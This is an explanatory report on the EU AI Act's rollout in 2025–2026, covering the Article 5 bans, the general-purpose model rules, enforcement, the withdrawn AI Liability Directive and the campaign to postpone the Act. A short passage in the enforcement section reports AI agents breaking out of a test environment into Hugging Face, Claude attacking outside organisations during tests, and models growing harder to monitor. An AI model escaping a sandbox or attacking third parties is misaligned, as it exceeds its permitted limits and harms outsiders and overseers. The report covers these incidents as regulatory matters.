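# The EU AI Act in 2025: First Rules, Pressure to Deregulate and the Digital Omnibus

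## The AI Act's staged start and the bans of 2 February 2025

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to phase in over three years. The first began to apply in 2025, while companies, some member states and the US government were pressing the EU to loosen or postpone the rest.

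The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out. Article 5 bans practices with an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A transparency tier covers systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems carry minimal risk, and the Act leaves them unregulated. High-risk systems come in two groups. Stand-alone systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Embedded systems are products that the laws in Annex I already regulate, or safety components of those products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or model and places it on the market,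 and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses a system in its work.

Under the original timetable in the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025. Most of the Act, including the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, was to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for embedded high-risk systems from 2 August 2027. An amending law of July 2026 moved the start to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for embedded ones.

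The high-risk requirements are general. The technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the matching legal requirement as met unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a company that does not use one must work out for itself what counts as, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and then prove that its system reaches it.

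Changing any of this requires a new law. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the law, and the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, amend it and must both approve the same text. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, with a draft in April 2021, a compromise in December 2023 and adoption in June 2024, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

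### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, and no safeguard can make them lawful. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool, by contrast, can make it comply through testing, documentation and human oversight.

Most of the bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so they bind the software company as well as the employer or police force that is its customer. For live facial recognition, Article 5 bans only the use, and a company may still develop and sell the system. Because the bans apply to practices rather than technologies, software that reads emotions from faces is illegal when an employer uses it on staff but classed as high-risk when a shop uses it on customers.

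The eight original bans, with the limits that Article 5 builds into each, are these:

| Article 5(1) | Practice | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour | Only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or social or economic situation | Same threshold of harm |
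| (c) | Social scoring on the basis of behaviour or personal traits | Only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted searches for particular people remain legal |
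| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, religion or philosophical belief, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data remains legal |
| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and missing persons, serious threats including terrorism, and suspects of listed crimes |

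A member state that wants its police to use the exceptions in point (h) must first pass a national law. A judge or an independent authority must then authorise each use, but in an emergency the police may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, now lists nine prohibitions because the amending law added a ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

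### Hard cases in the Commission's guidelines

The guidelines on Article 5 arrived two days after the bans took effect. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, approves the text only as a draft, which would become applicable on formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, those versions have been available since 29 July 2025. Companies subject to the bans therefore had to work from a draft for almost six months.

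The guidelines are not binding, even in their final form. The European Commission writes in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, that every case needs its own assessment, and that the examples are indicative. A company that relies on an example may still lose in court. That risk is greater where the Commission has followed the wording of Article 5 only loosely, as it has in places.

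The ban on crime prediction applies to AI systems that assess the risk that a person will offend solely by profiling the person or by assessing traits such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts or type of car. The European Commission assumes that the ban covers a police system that picks out likely terrorists by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Its tax example is less clear, since a tax authority has good reason to choose which returns to examine. In that example, an AI tool checks every taxpayer's return and flags possible tax crimes using double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred variables. The Commission concludes that the ban will normally apply here too, because no reasonable suspicion or other verifiable fact ties any particular taxpayer to a crime.

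If the authority also uses a mismatch between declared income and bank records, the prediction no longer rests on the profile alone. To prevent evasion, the Commission wants any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and it suggests that objective and verifiable facts established beforehand may qualify. It does not say how much weight such facts must carry relative to the profile, although for a statistical model with hundreds of inputs, whether the ban applies depends mostly on that weight. The ban does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences, and in principle it does not cover predictions about places.

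A police tool that is not banned because it does not rely solely on profiling is classed as high-risk instead. The drafters meant such tools to meet strict requirements, but the 2026 postponement delayed those requirements until December 2027. Until then, the law treats tools just inside and just outside the ban more differently than the drafters intended. Other laws partly make up for this, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside Article 5 may still be unlawful under, for example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

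The difficulty with emotion recognition is distinguishing observation from inference. Under the guidelines, software recognises an emotion if it infers from a smile that a person is happy, but not if it only detects the smile. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but an employer may not use a system that infers from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is angry with customers. Detecting a pilot's fatigue is legal because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. The distinction between observation and inference is small in practice, since a manager can infer from a smile count what the software may not.

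The European Commission also interprets this ban narrowly, as covering only systems that use biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) covers "AI systems to infer emotions" without mentioning biometric data, but the Commission reads in this condition to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. On this reading, the ban stops an employer from using software that detects anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but does not cover software that detects it from the words typed.

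The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces draws fine distinctions in call centres. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* quotes the Commission guidelines' example of a centre that illegally tracks its employees' emotions by webcam and voice recognition. Tracking customers' emotions is not illegal, as the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* notes, so the same program can be lawful for one speaker on a call and illegal for the other. The Commission would also allow a centre to analyse employees' emotions for their personal training, as long as the data do not reach the people responsible for personnel decisions. Article 5 contains exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court could reject the Commission's training exception.

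One of the examples on social scoring is weaker still. Article 5(1)(c) forbids, among other things, using a score against people in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission considers decisions about refugees' resettlement or employment that use data from refugee camps, such as how compliantly a person behaved there. It concludes that the ban does not apply because the data are relevant to the assessment, provided that the authorities follow migration law. But the Commission does not explain why conduct in a camp would be relevant to fitness for a job, although its conclusion depends on that.

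The ban on untargeted scraping covers creating or expanding a face recognition database. Article 5 therefore does not apply to a company that filled its database before 2 February 2025 and added nothing by untargeted scraping afterwards. Only data protection law and the rules on biometric identification limit what it can offer customers. To prevent evasion, the guidelines also count scraping as untargeted if a company scrapes one group of people after another until the result is the same as if it had collected everyone at once.

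### Rules without enforcers

Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists AI literacy among the obligations that started on 2 February 2025, the same day as the bans. In its original form, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, know enough about AI for the task. The level required depended on people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, and on the context of use. The duty applied regardless of risk tier, so it covered even an office whose staff only used a chatbot to draft letters. The Act prescribed no test, certificate or number of training hours, and its schedule of fines does not include Article 4.

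There was also no fine yet for breaking the bans, because the Act's chapter on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for other breaches.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would impose fines, and most missed the date. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the journalist 高 (2026) cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service showing that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance. Some countries may have chosen their authorities without completing the notification, but the figure still suggests that in much of the EU people had no obvious place to complain about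 a prohibited system.

The powers of investigation were delayed further, until the general date of 2 August 2026, because Article 113 sets no early date for the chapter that contains them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that day as the start of enforcement for prohibited practices, eighteen months after the bans took effect. The bans were still law in the meantime, since an EU regulation applies directly, and a person harmed by a banned system could in principle invoke Article 5 before a national court. That puts the work and the cost on the individual, who will often not know that the system exists.

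### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The lawmakers planned a similar interval for general-purpose AI models, mainly large language models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own systems. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them for authorities and for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over the AI. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations.

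For the first year, the Commission could not punish a breach. It could investigate these providers, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains the duties in detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must do so some other way. Unlike compliance with a harmonised standard, following the code creates no presumption of conformity.

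Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of the relevant providers are signatories, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's help site. But signing did not guarantee that a company would follow the code. By August 2026 many developers had published summaries of their training data with little detail or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

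### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's first tool of choice, and says the heavier powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

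Three weeks in, on 24 August 2026, the office took its first formal step by sending providers a "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers keep people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

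In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully" was an overstatement, because the high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year.

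Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had sent both companies requests about the incidents. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November, the Commission had sent more questions, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked for information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

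According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models were undergoing tests. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may also depend on which models were involved, since any already on the market may fall outside the exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship.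 Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to discuss which model versions are available in the EU.

The office doing this work is small. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, Stan found. That unit and the one for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, Politis reported. Staffing matters because the Commission depends heavily on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, calls for the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, also want the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

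All these steps concern models. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing the bans of February 2025, since the AI Office handles Article 5 only for systems whose provider also made the underlying model and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities will usually handle cases such as an employer's emotion tracker or a police force's prediction software. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises. Uuk reports that when the AI Board, which brings the member states together, met on 18 November 2026, governments shared their experience so far on several subjects, including prohibited practices.

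## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the turn to simplification

The AI Act's rules apply before harm occurs, and fines for breaking them don't go to the people harmed. Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it occurs. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed on 28 September 2022, calls safety and liability "two sides of the same coin" because safety rules reduce risks without removing them, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to follow those rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

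Under national rules based on fault, a victim must prove that someone acted wrongly, that damage occurred and that the wrongful act caused it. Opaque software can make this impossible or too expensive to prove. The proposed directive left the meaning of fault and damage to each country and changed only how a victim could prove a claim. Member states would have had to write its rules into national law within two years, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly.

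### Disclosure and presumption

Article 3, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it ("user" was the proposal's word for a deployer). The claimant had to present facts that made the claim plausible. Anyone who had not yet sued must first have asked the company for the evidence and been refused. Once a case had begun, the claimant had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant before seeking it from another company. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

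Article 4 created a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court accepts something as true until the defendant disproves it. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, on three conditions:

1. The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the duty breached was one directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
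2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

For the provider of a high-risk system, fault meant breaching the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy or security, or failing to correct a non-compliant system immediately. For a user, it meant, for example, ignoring the instructions or entering irrelevant data.

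The presumption therefore covered only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. In high-risk cases, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove that link, so a successful disclosure order could have weakened the claimant's argument for the presumption. For all other systems, it applied only if the court found that the link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

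### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company screens job applications with software that scores women lower because the developer trained it on records of mostly male hires. A qualified woman gets a low score and no interview. Hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the proposed AI Liability Directive used AI recruitment as an example where victims would need a court's help to get evidence.

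With the directive, she asks the developer for its records on the training data, and the developer refuses. She goes to court with her qualifications and, say, figures on how few women the company interviewed. The judge finds the claim plausible and orders disclosure. The records show that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria, which establishes fault. The judge considers it reasonably likely that the poor data lowered her score, and so presumes that it did. The developer can still rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that a model trained on balanced data would have scored her just as low.

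She must then prove damage, which the presumption does not cover. If two hundred people applied for one job, she may be unable to show that a fair score would have got her the job. Whether she can claim for the lost chance or for the discrimination itself depends on national law.

The proposal had another weakness in cases like hers. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal analysis by Cristina Frattone, one of the proposal's recitals suggested that it did not cover damage caused by a human assessment where the AI only supplied information or a recommendation. Many employers have a recruiter look at the ranking before sending a rejection. Frattone thinks courts could have closed this gap by ruling that a decision substantially shaped by the software does not count as a human assessment, but a claimant would have had to win that argument first.

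Without the directive, the applicant needs the same proof and depends on national procedure to get it. Verfassungsblog notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a private company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret in 2014. The applicant has a stronger position against the employer than against the developer, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But she has to find those facts, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that equality law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else.

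Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that victims of AI discrimination still have recourse under national law and that the differences between countries do not usually mean "massive differences in terms of outcome". That may be true of cases that reach judgment, but the directive would mainly have helped people who cannot get far enough to bring a case.

### What product liability covers

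The Commission had proposed the directive together with a revision of the EU's product liability rules, and the revision became law in October 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even when the manufacturer was not at fault. The definition of a product now includes software, so the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

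Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

For these kinds of damage, claimants do better than they would have under the withdrawn proposal. They do not have to prove fault and, as under the proposal, they can obtain evidence through the court. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it exists once the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers still have several defences, for example that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, or that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover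 it.

The revised law is much more useful to someone injured by a robot than to someone turned down by a scoring system. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability (Council of the EU, 2024). Pure economic loss is financial loss without any injury or damage to property, such as missing out on a salary or a loan on good terms. National law and other EU laws, such as the GDPR, continue to govern such losses and breaches of personality rights, which protect a person's privacy and dignity. Hiring and credit scoring are high-risk under the AI Act, but the harms they typically cause are among those that do not by themselves trigger liability under the revised law.

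The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern products marketed earlier. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", which would have meant the 10th. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this to "after 8 December", and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026.

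### The simplification agenda

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February. The programme's theme was simplification, with a target of cutting companies' administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Much of the argument for this came from a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (2025), Nannini notes that Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and also named fragmentation between national rules as a barrier to growth.

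The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annex to its work programme, lists 37 withdrawals, including the liability proposal, for which it cites "no foreseeable agreement". It adds that the Commission will assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the Financial Times a different reason. According to Dataconomy, she spoke of making Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, and of sparing companies extra reporting obligations.

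But the proposal contained no reporting obligations for companies. Its costs to companies would have come from lawsuits and insurance, so dropping it could do little to meet a target for reducing administrative burdens. In 2022 the Commission had even expected the proposal to help business, estimating that greater legal certainty would increase market value by €500 million to €1.1 billion.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, led the Parliament's work on the directive as its rapporteur. He told Kroet, in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, that the withdrawal was a "strategic mistake". He argued that it would leave a patchwork of 27 national systems, which would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only the largest technology companies.

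His argument about business is weaker than it sounds, because the proposal harmonised only rules of proof and let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants. A company selling across borders would still have needed advice on each country's law. Verfassungsblog therefore concludes that the withdrawal affects victims more than businesses.

### Did US pressure kill the directive?

On the day the Commission adopted the programme, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the world needed rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it" (quoted in eWeek, 2025). The Commission presented the programme to the Parliament the next day and was immediately suspected of yielding to Washington, which Virkkunen denied.

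Some evidence suggests that the Commission changed its mind suddenly. It had sent lawmakers an updated text as recently as July 2024. Three weeks before the withdrawal, Voss published a timetable running into 2026. Nannini reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was defending it in public on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had expressed interest in continuing with the proposal.

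The speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, since officials would have needed more than a few hours to prepare a list of 37 proposals to withdraw. Earlier pressure from the new US administration is harder to rule out, but the proposal was in trouble before the US election. On 24 October 2024, *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that several governments questioned the proposal's rationale. France wrote that it might "do more harm than good", according to Nannini. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania pointed out that they had no comparable disclosure procedure, and Czechia pointed out that no court cases showed a need for the law. Industry had objected even earlier. In July 2024, Euronews (2024) quoted the technology lobby CCIA Europe as calling additional liability rules "highly questionable and likely unnecessary".

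The Parliament was divided too. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, drafted an opinion for its internal market committee that called the directive "premature and unnecessary". The committee adopted its opinion on 20 May by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The vote is evidence that the Commission had allies, but it is little evidence of the Commission's motives, because it came three months after the Commission announced the withdrawal. The January draft and the governments' comments are better evidence because they came before Vance spoke.

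Voss told IAPP that industry lobbyists were to blame. Most likely, the Commission dropped the proposal because it was looking for laws to cut and few governments supported this one. US pressure may have made the decision easier, but nothing on record shows that it was necessary.

The lack of court cases is the governments' strongest argument. It may mean that existing law works, but it could equally mean that victims do not sue because they cannot get evidence, which was the Commission's reason for proposing the directive. Neither side had data to settle the question.

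### Withdrawal without a successor

In February the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the directive, and it allowed six months for debate. On 7 April 2025 civil society and consumer groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for new liability rules to fill "legal gaps". Nannini attributes a letter of the same date to Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei. That letter argued that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would supply them.

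Virkkunen answered members of the Parliament's legal affairs committee two days later. As Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, she said the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because member states implement directives in different ways, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing anything new. Her first point is fair, although the Commission chose a directive in 2022 precisely because it would fit into the different national systems. The same point also supports proposing a regulation instead, which she did not do.

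The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The final list omits a 2008 proposal on equal treatment that had been on the February list, so a proposal listed in February was not certain to be withdrawn.

No claimant has yet lost a case because of the withdrawal, since the rules could not have applied before 2028. Under Voss's timetable, the full Parliament would have voted in February 2026, and member states would have had two years to implement the directive. The withdrawal also ended plans for a review, due five years after the implementation deadline, of whether some AI operators should be liable without fault and carry insurance.

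Possible replacements include a regulation on liability for all software, which a study for the European Parliament recommended in September 2024, and rules for particular sectors, which according to Verfassungsblog are more feasible than a general law. The Parliament's public record of the file, *AI liability directive*, ends with the withdrawal and lists no successor.

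## The industry campaign to postpone the AI Act

The Commission could withdraw the liability directive on its own because it was only a proposal, but the AI Act was already law, so changing its dates required another law. In 2025, companies and several governments asked for a "stop the clock" amendment, which would postpone duties that the EU had adopted but that did not yet apply, without changing what those duties required.

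Repeal would have removed the high-risk rules permanently, and a change of substance would have altered what companies must do or which systems count as high-risk. A grace period on fines is milder than a postponement, because companies must still comply from the original date and only the fines are delayed. Poland later proposed such a grace period. According to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*, authorities would have supervised companies from the original date but imposed no fines for six to twelve months. A company selling biased hiring software would then have been breaking the AI Act from August 2026, and an authority could have acted against it by means other than fines. Under a postponement, the same company breaks no high-risk rule until the new date.

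The campaigners had a recent precedent for a postponement. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone parts of the EU's rules on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence, separately from its proposals to change their content. The Parliament skipped the committee stage and approved the postponement on 3 April, according to the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, a later appeal from the European Round Table for Industry (ERT). Lawmakers can pass a postponement quickly because they only have to agree on dates.

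### From a Polish paper to an open letter

Poland, which chaired the Council until the end of June, brought the idea to ministers. Its paper of 2 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), suggested reusing the sustainability mechanism for technology laws whose standards were not ready, such as the AI Act. The paper attributes the idea to stakeholders and offers it only for further analysis, although *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported it as the Polish government's proposal. Apart from the Commission, the only participants the paper names from Poland's April round table are 13 industry associations.

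Ministers discussed the paper on 6 June. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports that Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Germany was open to later deadlines because the standards were late, according to Heise's *AI Regulation*. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, objected: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Virkkunen said the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. She also complained that the debate was already making companies less willing to engage with the rules.

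On 27 June a letter from the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, *Urgent Concerns* (2025), asked for parts of the Act to wait until standards and compliance tools were ready. It also criticised the draft standards as too prescriptive and too far from international ones. Three days later Sifted published another letter in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), with close to 30 backers, mostly founders and investors. Swedish entrepreneur Johannes Schildt had started drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze.

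The best-known letter appeared on 3 July. The EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Press counts of the signatories ranged from "more than 45 companies" in The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) to 50 business leaders in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The initiative's own site lists 58 names, but the list may have grown since July 2025. It includes Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour. The signatories also wanted the rules themselves changed, as they sought the delay partly for "further simplification of the new rules".

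Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered the next day that "there is no grace period, there is no pause." According to IAPP, however, he was referring to the legal deadlines as they stood, and another spokesperson said all options remained open for the simplification package planned for later in the year. The Commission had also opened a consultation in June that, according to Pinsent Masons, mentioned possible changes to how high-risk systems are classified.

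On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts opposed delaying or reopening the Act. Their letter, the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. The signatories asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change, and pointed out that the Commission had not yet set up the advisory forum through which the Act gives civil society a formal role.

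Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report had supplied much of the case for simplification, joined the call for a pause on 16 September. In a speech published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that the bans had caused no major complications, but that the high-risk stage should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks". This argument is weaker than the one about missing standards, since many drawbacks of a rule become visible only when it applies. He also wanted enforcement to be based on judging models after the fact by their demonstrated risks. That would change the substance of the high-risk rules, which require companies to act before a system reaches the market.

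By October, Denmark, which chaired the Council, openly supported a pause, along with Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Stieffatre, "It's our fault if we're not ready" (*Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

### American pressure

American business groups supported the campaign from the start. CCIA Europe, whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, told the Commission on 5 June that companies needed more time for the general-purpose rules, and called for a pause at the end of the month, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. On 6 June Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote that the US Chamber of Commerce "strongly supports the delay". Their complaints included the Act's broad language and unclear obligations, which a delay would not fix.

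The US government's influence on the timetable is harder to trace. *Why the EU's landmark AI Act might not go as planned* (Gülen, 2025) listed pressure from foreign governments among the Commission's reasons for considering a postponement. In August President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he thought discriminated against American companies, though he did not single out the AI Act. The US had leverage over Europe. Draghi said in his speech that people cited Europe's reliance on American defence as one reason for accepting a trade deal largely on US terms. But the governments that asked for a pause mostly cited the late standards, a problem that existed regardless of US pressure.

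### Do companies need the standards?

Supporters of postponing the high-risk rules argued that companies need standards to comply, that the standards would be late, and that complying without them would be expensive, especially for small companies.

Companies are not legally required to follow the standards, since they can prove compliance in other ways, such as with an expert opinion. But Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, warn that authorities may distrust companies that do so. One manufacturer they interviewed could document how it had developed its AI system, but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance an authority would accept. For most companies, the incentives to follow the standards are "impractical to ignore", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players,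 experts warn*.

The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The Commission reported this in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025 into how the Commission oversees AI standards.

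The Commission had remedies other than postponement, however. If standards are late, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and these also create a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so but could issue guidance. Guidance would have shown companies what the Commission expected but would not have given them the presumption.

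### How late were the standards?

In autumn 2025 *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a letter from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance on behalf of small technology companies, stated that only 15 of the 45 standards "mandated by the AI Act" were available and that only eight of the 27 member states had named market surveillance authorities.

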